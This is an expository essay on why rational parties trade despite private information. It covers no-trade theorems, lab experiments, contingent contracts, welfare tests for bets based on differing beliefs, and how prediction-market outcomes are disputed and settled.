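Most useful contracts start from an inefficient position. If Vera needs drought insurance, Tom has a reason to deal with her even if he suspects she knows something about the weather. Morris (2009), in *Trade and Information*, models how strong suspicion can be before it prevents a deal. Suppose a sale at the usual price benefits the buyer and the seller by $100 each, but the seller may know of a defect that lowers the value by $1,000. If the buyer thinks the chance of a hidden defect is 5%, the buyer's expected gain is 0.95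 × $100 − 0.05 × $900 = $50. At 20%, the buyer expects to lose $100. The sale can go ahead if the chance is below 10%, which is the buyer's ordinary $100 gain divided by the $1,000 drop in value.

The buyer also has to expect uninformed sellers to take part. In this example, at a 5% risk, the buyer should refuse if an uninformed seller has less than about a 47% chance of selling, since too many offers would then come from sellers with something to hide. An uninformed seller has a similar worry about buyers who know of a hidden advantage. Trade can therefore stop because each side thinks the other is afraid. Morris considers this one of several reasons why markets for asset-backed securities shut down in autumn 2008, even for assets with no obvious losses.

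People may also disagree about how to read the evidence. In another of Morris's examples, Vera has private information about an event with two equally likely outcomes. She thinks her information is right 75% of the time, and Tom thinks it is right two-thirds of the time. Vera predicts the outcome. Tom pays her $24 if she is right, and she pays him $60 if she is wrong. Vera expects to gain $3 and Tom expects to gain $4. Tom knows that she is better informed, but he has already allowed for that, so her willingness to bet does not deter him. Gagnon-Bartsch, in *Disagreement, Information, and Trade*, finds that trades of this kind follow the direction of the disagreement, not of the private information. If the two traders swapped information, a trade in the same direction could still appeal to both.

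Replacing common knowledge with something weaker can also allow trade. On pattern 3 in the weather example, each trader knows that the bet appeals to the other at first sight. But this is not common knowledge, because Tom would refuse on pattern 1 and Vera on pattern 5. In general, adding any fixed number of further levels of "each knows that the other knows" does not rule out trade. Morris reports that trade is approximately ruled out if people are nearly certain at every level.

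Finally, one trader may doubt that the other is thinking carefully. Suppose that half the time Tom fails to follow the argument and accepts the bet when he sees 4 or 5. If Vera sees 3 or 4 and he accepts, the chance of rain is 62.5%, so she should bet. In *No trade and yes trade theorems for heterogeneous priors*, Gizatulina and Hellman (2019) argue that even people with different priors will not speculate if their rationality is common knowledge, but that a slight suspicion of irrationality on one side is enough to make trade acceptable. Few negotiators could rule out such a suspicion.

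### Which differences in priors lead to trade

The third premise is weaker than a common prior. Vera and Tom may disagree about the chance of rain, as long as they agree on how often a given forecast comes before rain. In *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information*, Morris (1994) examined which disagreements are compatible with no trade. Zhang (2011), in slides with the same title, explains that the answer depends on when people trade and what their contracts can cover. If they can sign contracts on both the signals and the outcome before any signal arrives, they will trade unless their beliefs are concordant. If the contracts rely on people reporting their own signals honestly, fewer trades are possible, so a wider range of disagreements is compatible with no trade.

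Once the signals are public, people trade again only if they disagree about how far the news shifts the odds. Suppose Vera puts the chance of rain at 60% and Tom puts it at 40%, and they have already bet as much as each is willing to risk. Then clouds appear, and both think clouds are three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Vera moves to 82% and Tom to 67%. They still disagree, but each has tripled the odds of rain, so neither wants to change the bet. If Tom instead thought clouds were only twice as likely before rain, he would move to 57%, and the two would bet again.

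### Whether rational people can have different priors

The game theorist John Harsanyi argued in 1968 that people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. On this view, every honest disagreement comes from a difference in information, so an offer to bet is always a warning that the other person may know something you don't. Aumann noticed that his theorem might count against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions often keep disagreeing. But he did not think this settled the matter, because they may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

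Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson go further in *Are Disagreements Honest?*, an essay excerpted by Econlib. They stress that someone's opinion is a powerful summary of everything they know. For people with a common prior, learning that opinion should be enough to remove any disagreement caused by different information.

Morris objects that rationality, as economists normally define it, does not require a common prior. A rational person updates consistently but may start with any beliefs. Morris also cites a 1998 objection by Faruk Gul that in most situations the parties have always had some private information, so it is unclear what it means to say that they once shared the same beliefs.

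One response is to define a common prior by people's present beliefs. Yossi Feinberg did this in 2000 and found that people's beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when they could never have common knowledge that they disagree. Morris points out that this makes the no-trade theorem nearly circular, because its assumption amounts to its conclusion. He also cites Barton Lipman's result that a common prior has no implications for any finite number of levels of belief. Asking people what they think, and what they think others think, will therefore never prove that they share a prior.

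The dispute matters less to a negotiator than it may seem. If the other side still wants to bet after both sides have fully explained their reasons, the explanation is a different prior, a mistake in reasoning, withheld information, or some motive other than belief, such as a need for insurance. The negotiator has to judge which is most likely. It is easier to assume a common prior for two copies of one AI model than for a founder and a buyer with different careers. Even if priors differ, it is an open question whether such a bet is good for both sides.

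### Whether people draw the right conclusion

In the laboratory, people trade far more than the theorem predicts. In *No trade*, Carrillo and Palfrey (2011) found that pairs traded between 19% and 35% of the time, depending on the rules, even though no trade could benefit both sides. In a version with 86 Princeton students (Carrillo and Palfrey 2007), a seller and a buyer each saw a private number between 0 and 100. The asset's value, which was the same for both, was the average, the lower or the higher of the two numbers. Either the seller named a price for the buyer to accept or reject, or both named prices at once.

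Suppose the value is the average of the seller's and buyer's numbers, and the seller sees 40. The seller expects the asset to be worth 45, so selling at 60 appears to yield a profit of 15. But a buyer who ignores what the seller may know will pay 60 only after seeing a number of at least 70. Such buyers see 85 on average, which makes the asset worth 62.5 on average, so the seller loses an average of 2.5 per sale. Sellers in the 2007 data lost on average under five of the six sets of rules. They showed no clear improvement over 20 rounds, although they learned the buyer's number after each one.

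Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2011), in *No-Trade in the Laboratory*, found more learning. Their 2008 working paper covers 280 participants in seven versions of a market with 30 rounds. The asset was worth up to £1, and its value was the sum of two clues and some random noise. In the main versions, each participant saw one clue, then named a price for buying and a price for selling. In some versions, both sides also received 5 pence for every trade, which created a real gain. Angrisani and colleagues report how often pairs traded:

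| Version of the market | First five rounds | Last five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no gain from trade | 30% | 7.3% |
| Little noise, 5 pence each per trade | 35% | 30.7% |
| More noise, no gain from trade | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| More noise, no gain, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |

Participants did not see the problem at first, but they became more cautious after losing money. They learned more slowly when noise made it easier to blame a loss on bad luck. In the last version, nobody had private information, but pairs still traded about a tenth of the time, perhaps because they were bored or disagreed about what the clues meant, so that rate is a fairer benchmark than zero. Longer experience may also explain part of the contrast with the Princeton students. In the version with little noise and no gain, trade fell from 26% in the first ten rounds to 19% in the next ten and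 11% in the last ten, so a 20-round experiment would have shown only a modest decline.

Experiments with bets like the one on rain test how many steps of reasoning people take. Angrisani and colleagues report that participants in a study by Sonsino, Erev and Gilat bet frequently and cut back only slowly. Ylva Søvik repeated the study with several changes, including raising the stakes and requiring participants to decide in advance whether to bet for each signal they might receive. Participants bet much less often, and their choices were consistent with two to four steps of reasoning.

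Magnani and Oprea (2026), in *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade*, investigated which mental limits lead to these trades. They gave each of 250 online participants a red or a blue item. One colour was worth $10 and the other $2, and each participant received a private clue that was right 70% of the time. Two people with different items could swap if both agreed, but each would pay a $2 fee.

Someone with a bad clue about their own item might expect it to be worth $4.40 and the other item $7.60, so swapping seems to gain them $1.20 after the $2 fee. But if the other person agrees to swap only when they also have a bad clue, the clues cancel out and each item is equally likely to be the valuable one. Both people then lose $2 on average by swapping. Even so, 66% of participants with a bad clue agreed to swap.

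The researchers then showed participants both clues, so they no longer had to infer anything from the other person's willingness to swap. When the clues conflicted, 32% still agreed to swap. Between 10% and 20% agreed to swap when their own clue was favourable, which Magnani and Oprea attribute to erratic choice. From these differences, they estimate that 33% to 54% of participants ignored what the other person's willingness implied, 33% chose erratically, and 14% to 32% gave too much weight to their own clue. Many participants did more than one of these.

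Overconfidence did not explain the results. In a second set of tasks, the accuracy of a participant's clue depended on their score in a reasoning test. Participants swapped more often, but the increase was unrelated to how highly they rated themselves compared with others. Low ability did not explain the results either, since participants who did better on cognitive tests traded more. Participants received no feedback between decisions, so the study cannot show whether they would have learned from it.

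Negotiators may be more like these participants than like experienced traders, because many of them sign a particular kind of contingent contract only once. So they may need to ask explicitly what the other side would have to know to want the deal.

### Contracts that survive private information

An offer reveals nothing if the other side would make it no matter what they knew. This is why a contingent contract can sometimes work when private information prevents agreement on a fixed price.

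In the earlier example of adverse selection, Tom would not pay enough for a 75% share of Vera's venture, because only she knew whether it would earn $140 or $40 on average. If an audit will later show which kind it is, Tom can agree in advance to pay $82.50 if the venture is good and $7.50 if it is bad. Both are $15 better off in either case, so Vera signs whichever kind she has, and Tom has no reason to take her willingness to sign as a sign that the venture is bad.

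The drug company contract at $105 million with approval and $25 million without it works the same way. The buyer gains equally in either case, so the seller learns nothing about the drug from the buyer's willingness to sign. At prices of $115 million and $15 million, a risk-neutral buyer gains on average only if the chance of approval is below 75%, so the seller learns that the buyer puts the chance below that. At $125 million and $5 million, the limit falls to 62.5%. A party should therefore worry more about the other side's enthusiasm when more of the contract is a bet.

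Both sides may have private information that will come out later. de Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019), in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information*, give the example of a laptop maker and a chip supplier. Each knows whether its own parts will be old or new, and puts the chance that the other's will be new at 50%. The supplier is risk-averse and the laptop maker is risk-neutral. They could give the supplier a third of whatever profit results, or make its pay depend only on which chip it delivers:

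| Components | Chip | Total profit | Supplier's pay with a one-third share | Supplier's pay by type of chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | $12 million | $4 million | $3.5 million |
| Old | New | $12 million | $4 million | $4.5 million |
| New | Old | $9 million | $3 million | $3.5 million |
| New | New | $15 million | $5 million | $4.5 million |

Paying by type of chip removes the supplier's risk without changing either side's average income, whichever parts they have. The gain here is small, worth less than $20,000 to the supplier. But the supplier does not have to persuade anyone that the new chip will be ready, because it receives the extra $1 million only if it delivers one.

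De Clippel and colleagues also model how the two might reach such a deal. Each side proposes a contract, then decides whether to insist on it and risk a breakdown. As that risk shrinks, the efficient agreements in their example approach payment by type of chip. Contingent terms limit the damage from suspicion because they let either side propose a contract that the other would accept in every case. The results depend on the information becoming public, or at least verifiable, by the time the parties carry out the contract.

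Sometimes a party offers a bet to learn from whether the other side accepts it. Suppose half of all builders finish 90% of their jobs on time, the other half finish only 50% on time, and a customer cannot tell them apart. The customer offers a bonus of $1,000 for finishing on time and a penalty of $4,000 for finishing late. A reliable builder expects to gain $500 from these terms, while an unreliable one expects to lose $1,500 and refuses. When a builder accepts, the customer can raise the estimated chance of finishing on time from 70% to 90%.

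The penalty in Morris's prediction game has the same effect. Vera loses $60 if she is wrong and wins only $24 if she is right, so she should accept only if she thinks her information is right more than 71% of the time. She also has no reason to lie about it, because by her own estimate she would lose an average of $39 by predicting the opposite of what she believes.

Accepting a penalty shows what a person believes, but that belief may be wrong. An overconfident builder will accept the $4,000 penalty as readily as a reliable one, and a builder close to bankruptcy may accept it because it has no money left to collect. The customer's terms are also evidence, so if the customer is keen on a large penalty for delay, the builder should ask whether the planning permission is likely to come through on time.

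## Whether both sides gain when they bet on opposite beliefs

Two people can tell each other everything they know and still disagree. If Vera and Tom then bet on rain, neither has to worry that the other is hiding a better forecast. The bet is a Pareto improvement by the usual definition because both expect to gain, but it only moves money between them. Economists disagree about whether to judge such an agreement as favorably as a sale or an insurance policy.

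### Agreement for incompatible reasons

The usual case for voluntary trade rests on the Pareto principle that an outside observer should favour an option if everyone involved prefers it. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, argues that this is too simple. A preference alone gives the observer no reason to favour an option, since a smoker may prefer to go on smoking even though stopping would be better on the whole. The thinking behind the preference can provide a reason, but if people reach the same preference from conflicting premises, the observer cannot accept all their reasons at once. Mongin called this spurious unanimity, and his argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because both are confident.

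Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, describe a plan to renovate a pedestrian mall in Ithaca, New York. Half the town supports it because they expect crowds of tourists and more business, and the other half because they expect a pleasanter town centre without the crowds. The whole town is in favour, and everyone knows that half of it will be disappointed, but each half expects that to be the other half.

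Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, use three examples to distinguish bets on opposite beliefs from ordinary trades. In the first, Alice and Bob each have an apple and a banana. Alice would give two bananas for an apple, and Bob would give two apples for a banana, so she swaps her banana for his apple.

In the second, Ann and Bill each have $1. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that Ann will take both dollars if oil costs more than $100 then, and Bill will take both if it doesn't. Each expects to end up with $1.33, although they have only $2 between them.

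The same equations describe both trades, but only the second depends on beliefs that cannot both be right.

The third example shows why we should not object to every trade between people who disagree. Agnes has an idea for a start-up and gives it a 90% chance of success, but she does not want to risk her own $1 million. Barry, a risk-neutral investor, gives it only 30%. He puts up the money in return for half the profit, so he gains $5 million if the company succeeds and loses $1 million if it fails. That is a good investment for him at any chance of success above one in six, so the deal does not depend on their disagreement.

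### The no-betting test

Gilboa and colleagues turn this distinction into a test with two parts. A trade passes if:

- every party involved prefers it by their own probabilities, and
- some single set of probabilities exists under which every party would still prefer it.

Nobody has to hold the shared probabilities. Agnes and Barry's deal passes because both would want it if, for example, they put the chance of success at 50%. The oil bet fails because Ann gains on average only if the chance of a high price is above 50%, and Bill gains only if it is below.

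More generally, people whose incomes are certain cannot pass the test just by moving money among themselves. A cautious or risk-neutral person will trade a certain amount for an uncertain one only if the uncertain amount is larger on average. For everyone to accept the trade using the same probabilities, everyone's average would have to rise, which is impossible when the total stays the same.

Gilboa and colleagues also show that when parties want a trade that fails the second part, a bookmaker who knows their attitudes to risk could design a bet that at least two of them would accept even if their incomes were certain. The bookmaker could also keep a fee. The bookmaker would not need to know anyone's probabilities, because the parties' willingness to trade reveals enough about them.

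The test does not require that knowledge either. A regulator who sees that the parties want to trade needs only the payoffs in each outcome and a reasonable assumption about each party's caution. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) shows that a computer can then quickly check whether suitable shared probabilities exist.

### The belief-neutral test

*A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs* (Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong, 2014) starts with a story in which the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson argued over what was inside a pillow. Joe thought there was a 90% chance that it was natural down, while Bob put the chance at 10% and thought polyester was more likely. They bet $100 and agreed that the winner would replace the pillow for $50, since they had to cut it open to settle the bet. Each expected to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100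 = $35.

Together they were certain to lose $50, which an observer can see without knowing anything about pillows. By Joe's probabilities, the bet moves an average of $80 from Bob to Joe and destroys a pillow, so both would do better if Bob gave Joe $80 instead. By Bob's probabilities, both would do better if Joe gave Bob $80. At any probability in between, some gift would also leave both better off than the bet.

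The belief-neutral test generalises this reasoning. An arrangement fails if it is inefficient under every weighted average of the parties' beliefs, and passes if it is efficient under all of them. In a second version, the observer chooses a weight for each person's utility and compares arrangements by their weighted total.

A bet can fail the test even if it destroys nothing. Suppose Vera and Tom each have $100, and each person's utility is the square root of their money. They bet $36 at even odds, and each is 60% confident of winning. Each expects a utility of 10.2, compared with 10 without the bet. But the winner will have a utility of about 11.7 and the loser 8, so their combined utility falls from 20 to 19.7 whoever wins. If neither minded risk, the total would stay the same, so there would be neither a gain nor a loss under this version of the test.

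The test is sometimes inconclusive. In another version of the story, Bob thinks there is a 90% chance that the pillow is poisonous, and Joe thinks there is a 10% chance. Removing a poisonous pillow would be worth $100, which makes cutting it open worthwhile if the chance of poison is above one-third. That threshold lies between the two men's estimates, so whether cutting the pillow open is worthwhile depends on whose belief is used. Brunnermeier and colleagues recommend leaving people alone in such cases.

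The two tests also treat the original pillow bet differently. Under the no-betting test, the bet does not count as an improvement, but neither does calling it off, because both men want to bet. The belief-neutral test ranks the intact pillow above the bet because it disregards preferences based on each man's own probabilities. This stronger conclusion requires evidence that somebody's beliefs are distorted. Brunnermeier and colleagues point to people who invest heavily in their own employer or in companies close to their profession, and tend to lose money. People seeking insurance would make the opposite investments, and people with superior knowledge should profit, so mistaken beliefs are the likely explanation.

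The result of the no-betting test therefore depends on where the parties start. In a two-person example, Gilboa and colleagues show that the test would stop people with safe incomes from betting but give no reason to undo a bet they had already made. The test supports no move away from safe incomes, from the bet the parties would most like to make, or from any position in between.

Both tests assume that people maximise expected utility. *Betting Under Common Beliefs* (Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub, 2026) shows that when one person overweights or underweights some probabilities, an efficient arrangement may involve betting even though everyone starts from the same probabilities. For example, someone who buys lottery tickets may know the odds. Joe and Bob may also have enjoyed their bet enough to justify the price of a pillow, but an observer would have to ask them to find out.

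### Stricter versions

The second part of the no-betting test is easy to satisfy because the shared probabilities can be anything. Gilboa and colleagues defend this by arguing that if the parties disagree, at least one is wrong, so they may all be wrong. But if someone adds to the analysis a far-fetched outcome in which the bet makes everybody extremely happy, any bet passes this part, because both sides would want it if they thought that outcome likely enough.

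*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu 2017) closes this loophole by requiring the shared probabilities to match any that the parties already agree on. In Qu's version of the pillow story, Alice and Bob agree that there is a 10% chance of a valuable goose-down filling, which would earn them $30 each. They disagree about the other two possibilities, ordinary feathers and polyester. If the filling is either of those, the loser pays the winner $10 and also pays $90 for the pillow. Each sees an 80% chance of winning and a 10% chance of losing, and so expects to gain $1.

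This bet passes the no-betting test because both would want it if they believed the chances were 70% for goose down, 20% for feathers and 10% for polyester. It fails Qu's test because they agree that the chance of goose down is only 10%. At that chance, together they lose $75 on average, so at least one of them must expect to lose under any shared belief that keeps goose down at 10%.

Gayer and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which each party must think the trade is good for all the others too. In their example, Ada gives her start-up a 90% chance of success and is willing to work 16 hours a day on it for three years. Babbage, who gives it a 30% chance, invests $1 million for half the profit. Both would sign if they both believed the chance was 90%, so the deal passes the no-betting test. But it fails the stricter rule, because Babbage thinks Ada is making a mistake.

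| Test | Must the parties want the trade by their own beliefs? | Which shared beliefs must support it? |
|---|---|---|
| No-betting | Yes | At least one, of any kind |
| Qu's version | Yes | At least one that keeps the probabilities they agree on |
| Gayer and colleagues' version | Yes | The actual belief of each party |
| Belief-neutral | No | Every weighted average of their beliefs |

### How packaging changes the verdict

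The sale of the drug company shows a weakness in the no-betting test. The contract sets the price at $105 million if the drug is approved and $25 million if it is not. It passes the test at any probability of approval, because each side gains $5 million in either case.

If the buyer pays $115 million on approval and $15 million otherwise, the seller gains on average when the chance of approval is above 25%, and the buyer gains when it is below 75%. This contract also passes the test, because both sides would want it at any shared probability between those figures. But it combines the safer contract with a $10 million bet on approval, and that bet fails the test on its own, because the seller gains on average only if the chance is above 50% and the buyer only if it is below 50%.

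If neither side minds risk, a bet of any size can pass in this way. In the table, a negative price means the seller pays the buyer.

| Price with approval | Price without | Shared chances of approval at which both gain |
|---|---|---|
| $105 million | $25 million | Any |
| $115 million | $15 million | 25% to 75% |
| $125 million | $5 million | 37.5% to 62.5% |
| $1,105 million | −$975 million | 49.75% to 50.25% |
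| The $10 million bet alone | | None |

In the fourth row, a bet of $1 billion passes because it comes with $10 million of real value.

Risk aversion limits the scope for this. If both parties have CARA utility and a risk tolerance of $50 million, the range for the second contract shrinks to between about 67% and 71%. At prices of $117 million and $13 million, the range disappears, although both parties would still sign. Large institutions with a high risk tolerance can therefore get around the test most easily, and they also make the largest bets.

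The contract at $115 million and $15 million fails the stricter rule that Gayer and colleagues propose. If the seller's own estimate of 80% is right, the buyer loses $1 million on average, so the seller cannot think the deal is good for both. The contract does pass the belief-neutral test with equal weights if the parties are risk-neutral, because their combined gain is $10 million under every belief.

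Packaging matters because the parties choose a contract's terms and what to compare it with. A lawyer who wanted a bet approved could attach it to a useful sale, and an adviser who wanted a bet to look attractive could compare the whole package with no deal. Comparing the package with the $105 million and $25 million contract instead separates the value of the sale from the value of the bet.

Splitting a deal into steps can cause the opposite problem. Gayer and colleagues construct two steps that each pass the no-betting test but fail it when combined. Both parties would want the first step if the chance of a certain event were between 33% and 40%, and the second if it were between 60% and 67%, but there is no probability at which both would want the complete change. This cannot happen if the parties start with safe incomes and every step only moves existing money between them, because the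 first step would then be a bet and would fail the test.

### Whether beliefs differ from tastes

All these tests assume that a belief can be mistaken. The statistician Leonard Savage showed in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities and utilities together from their choices. On one reading of his theory, the probabilities are only part of a mathematical description of what the person prefers. Ann's wish to have money when oil is expensive would then need no more justification than Alice's taste for apples.

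*Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs* (Crès and Tvede, 2018) summarises related objections that Darrell Duffie raised in 2014. Duffie sees no compelling philosophical reason to ban speculation between consenting people. He also points out that choices alone cannot show whether two people differ in their beliefs or in how much they value money in different circumstances. Ann might put the chance of expensive oil at 50% but value a dollar twice as much if it happens, perhaps because she drives a long way to work. Her bet with Bill would then insure her against expensive oil, but she would make the same choices as someone who puts the chance at two-thirds and values a dollar the same either way.

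Gilboa and colleagues accept that the Savage-style view is coherent but doubt that it fits how people use probabilities, since people ask experts how much Greenland will warm but not whether they should like carrots. Gayer and colleagues add that a person's utility still matters after the event, when their earlier probabilities no longer do. These replies give good reasons to treat beliefs as open to correction, but they do not solve Duffie's practical problem. An observer can address that problem only by asking people why they want to trade or by finding out what risks they already bear.

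Gilboa and colleagues are cautious about regulation. They think the case for it is strongest when institutions manage other people's money. Someone may be entitled to bet their own savings on an unusual forecast, but it is harder to defend a pension fund that does so with its members' money. A regulator might ask the fund and an investment bank to show one set of probabilities under which a large deal between them benefits both.

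### Information that bets pay for

Bets can also benefit people who do not take part in them, or the side that loses. Brunnermeier and colleagues give an example in which two traders do not know whether their incomes are safe or carry opposite risks. If the incomes are risky, the traders could insure each other. One of them can pay to find out, but the other learns the answer for free from the trade that follows. When they hold the same beliefs, the trader who pays receives only half the total benefit, so both might decline to buy useful information.

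Disagreement gives a trader more reason to pay for information about which risks to insure, because knowing this makes it safer to bet more on the remaining disagreement. A moderate difference in beliefs can therefore lead a trader to buy information that benefits both sides. But the extra betting makes both incomes more volatile, which reduces the information's value to the pair. If the disagreement is large, the trader may pay more for the information than it is worth to the two of them together.

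This argument supports some betting in markets where prices spread information widely. It is weaker in the drug company example, because the regulators will announce their decision whether or not the buyer and seller bet on it.

### Three conditions that leave only laissez-faire

Crès and Tvede argue that no rule against betting can be consistent. They propose three conditions that a reasonable regulator might accept:

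- **Unanimity:** allow any trade that benefits everyone involved if they all hold the same beliefs.
- **Merging:** if several unrelated trades are each allowed, and each is between people who share a belief, allow them when they arrive together.
- **Dropping:** if two unrelated trades are allowed together, allow either one alone.

They prove that the only rule satisfying all three is to allow every trade the parties want. To illustrate, they add two cautious people, Cai and Djal, to the oil bet. Cai has $2 if oil is expensive and 10 cents if it is cheap, and Djal has the reverse. Cai shares Ann's belief that the chance of expensive oil is two-thirds, and Djal shares Bill's belief that it is one-third.

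1. Cai gives Ann $1 if oil is expensive, and Ann gives Cai $1 if it is cheap. Cai gets insurance and Ann expects a profit. They hold the same belief, so the regulator allows the trade.
2. Bill and Djal make the mirror-image trade, which the regulator allows for the same reason.
3. By the merging condition, the regulator allows both trades together.
4. All four people now hold exactly what they would have held if Ann had bet with Bill, and Cai and Djal had insured each other.
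5. By the dropping condition, the regulator must allow Ann and Bill's bet on its own.

The same construction works for any other bet, because one can always imagine partners who share each bettor's belief.

A defender of the no-betting test has to give up the merging condition. No single belief makes both Ann and Bill better off, so the combined package fails the test, even though they never dealt with each other. Cai could therefore lose useful insurance because of a trade between strangers. Crès and Tvede compare the situation to religion. No single probability that God exists would justify both the believer's way of life and the unbeliever's, but few people would want a regulator to intervene.

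A regulator could avoid the problem by looking at who trades with whom, which would distinguish Ann's deal with Cai from her bet with Bill. Crès and Tvede reply that people would then waste effort finding partners whose involvement made a bet look acceptable. If the regulator must also ignore how people reach their final holdings, the only policy left is laissez-faire.

The proof is a serious obstacle for a regulator who wants a general rule, but it matters less to a negotiator deciding whether to sign, who doesn't have to treat other people's trades consistently. The seller of the drug company can refuse the extra $10 million bet without deciding whether the law should forbid it.

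### When restricting bets helps

Even if most bets are mistakes for someone, banning them may not help everyone. Blume and colleagues give an example in which two people have logarithmic utility, and one puts the chance of an event at 60% while the other puts it at 40%. After they trade, the first has 60% of their combined income if the event happens and 40% if it does not, and the second has the rest. Splitting the income equally in both cases would make both people better off only if the true chance is between about 45% and 55%. Outside that range, the person with the better forecast would be worse off with the equal split.

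The harm can be much greater when people bet repeatedly. In Blume and colleagues' main model, two people share a constant total income, and in each period each is equally likely to receive two-thirds of it or one-third. They can insure each other completely, but they can also bet on who will receive the larger share. If one person knows the odds are even and the other believes their own chance of receiving the smaller share is 55%, the mistaken person buys too much insurance. That person's consumption drifts towards zero over the long run, and the harm is equivalent to a permanent cut in consumption of about 6%. The mistaken person attributes the losses to bad luck and expects to recover.

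Blume and colleagues then compare ways of limiting these trades. They let the true chance and both people's beliefs lie anywhere between 45% and 55%, and judge each market by how the worse-off person fares in the worst case. Allowing people only to save and borrow, without contracts on who has the good year, is worth as much to that person as a permanent 22% rise in consumption. Keeping the contracts but capping what a person can owe in any outcome at two years' average income is worth 20%, and a tax on transactions is worth about 14%.

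These figures depend on assumptions that favour restrictions. The people in the model never learn from experience, total income never varies, and a worst-case standard gives most weight to large mistakes. Unrestricted markets do better than saving and borrowing alone if the true chance is 50% and everyone's beliefs are within one percentage point of it.

A limit on what people can owe can stop most betting without preventing insurance. In this model, the best limit is 36% of a year's average income. People who agreed on the correct probabilities could insure each other fully without owing more than 33%.

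## Verifying the outcome and preventing its manipulation

The buyer of the drug company can agree to pay $25 million now and another $80 million on approval, but the seller also needs to know that the second payment will arrive when it is due. That depends on four conditions, each of which can fail:

- Both parties must read the event the same way. If regulators approve the drug only for a rare form of the disease, the seller will call that approval and the buyer may not.
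- Someone whom both trust must observe the event. Regulators publish their decisions, but if payment depended on the buyer's private test results, the seller would have to take the buyer's word for them.
- Neither side should be able to change the outcome cheaply. A buyer who controls the application could withdraw it.
- The loser must be able to pay, and someone must be able to make them. A buyer who has gone bankrupt by the time of the decision will not pay the $80 million.

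An event is verifiable if a court, arbitrator or program can establish it well enough to enforce payment.

### Ambiguous terms

People can agree on every word of a contract and still disagree about what it requires. *A Matter of Interpretation* (Grant, Kline and Quiggin, 2009) illustrates this with a pack of cards. A card may be all white, all black, all red, or white at the top and black at the bottom. Rowena sees only the bottom half of the card they draw, and Colin only the top. If the card is white, each has $2. If it is black, she has $1 and he has $3, and if it is red, she has $3 and he has $1. They agree that Colin will pay Rowena $1 on a black card and she will pay him $1 on a red one, which should leave each with $2 every time.

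Rowena has $1, sees black on the two-coloured card and expects a payment. Colin has $2, sees white and thinks he owes nothing. They have only $3 between them, so one of them will end up with $1 whoever wins the argument. If they foresee such disputes, they may insure each other only partly or not at all. More detailed terms let them share more risk but also give them more to argue about. Grant and colleagues find that risk-averse people are more willing to accept ambiguous terms, because they gain more from sharing risk. Parties can avoid an argument by naming a fixed sum for a broken promise, instead of promising to cover whatever loss it causes.

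Prediction markets, where traders buy claims that typically pay $1 if an event happens, provide many examples of disputed wording. On Polymarket, a large prediction market platform, traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. Trading exceeded $200 million, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). Zelenskyy attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that it was not a matching set or that he wore no tie. The market settled as "No".

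Another market asked whether Strategy, a company known for holding bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May 2026. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company made a sale before the deadline but disclosed it only afterwards. Traders therefore disagreed about whether a sale counted if it had not yet been made public. They twice challenged a proposed "No" and forced a vote, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*. On 3 June, "No" won with 98.6% of the voting power, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026).

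A platform that clarifies its rules while a market is open may change the meaning of existing bets. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,549 official clarifications across about 185,000 Polymarket questions. Most came after the question had gone to the system that would settle it, but before anyone had proposed an answer.

### The oracle problem

Polymarket pays its traders through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain by repeating the same calculations. These programs cannot look up the news directly, because the computers might receive different answers at different times. They need an oracle, which is the person, institution or mechanism that reports the outcome. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) describes the oracle problem as the challenge of getting reliable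 outside information into such a system.

An automatic data feed can report a share price or a football score, but it can't resolve questions that require judgment, such as what counts as a suit. Traders on Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, have to trust the exchange to determine outcomes. Its staff check sources that it names in advance, such as government statistics and league results, and a committee handles ambiguous cases.

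Polymarket instead relies largely on UMA, a system in which the holders of a digital token act as judges:

1. Someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. If nobody challenges the answer within a set period, usually between two hours and two days, it stands.
3. A challenger must post an equal bond. The first challenge can reset the question so that someone can propose a new answer.
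4. After a further challenge, UMA's token holders vote in proportion to the tokens they have committed. An answer needs 65% to win.

Few proposed answers are disputed. Nechepurenko found 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposed answers, or about 1%. Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes and found that 54% ended in a ruling that the answer had been proposed too early. Many disputes are therefore about timing and do not suggest an attempt to cheat.

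### How someone can capture a vote

When the true answer to a question becomes clear, claims on the wrong answer trade for almost nothing. A trader who can swing the vote could buy these claims and collect $1 on each.

Liu and colleagues compare the possible gain from such an attack with the tokens that the attacker would have to put at risk. Suppose an attacker could gain $1.3 million from a false result, and voters have committed tokens worth $2 million. At a 65% threshold, the attacker needs to control $1.3 million of those tokens. The attack does not pay if a dishonest voter forfeits them. In general, the market is safe if

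value of committed tokens ≥ possible gain ÷ share of votes needed to win

If the same $2 million also backs a second market of this kind, the attacker could gain $2.6 million and lose the $1.3 million only once. The two markets together need $4 million.

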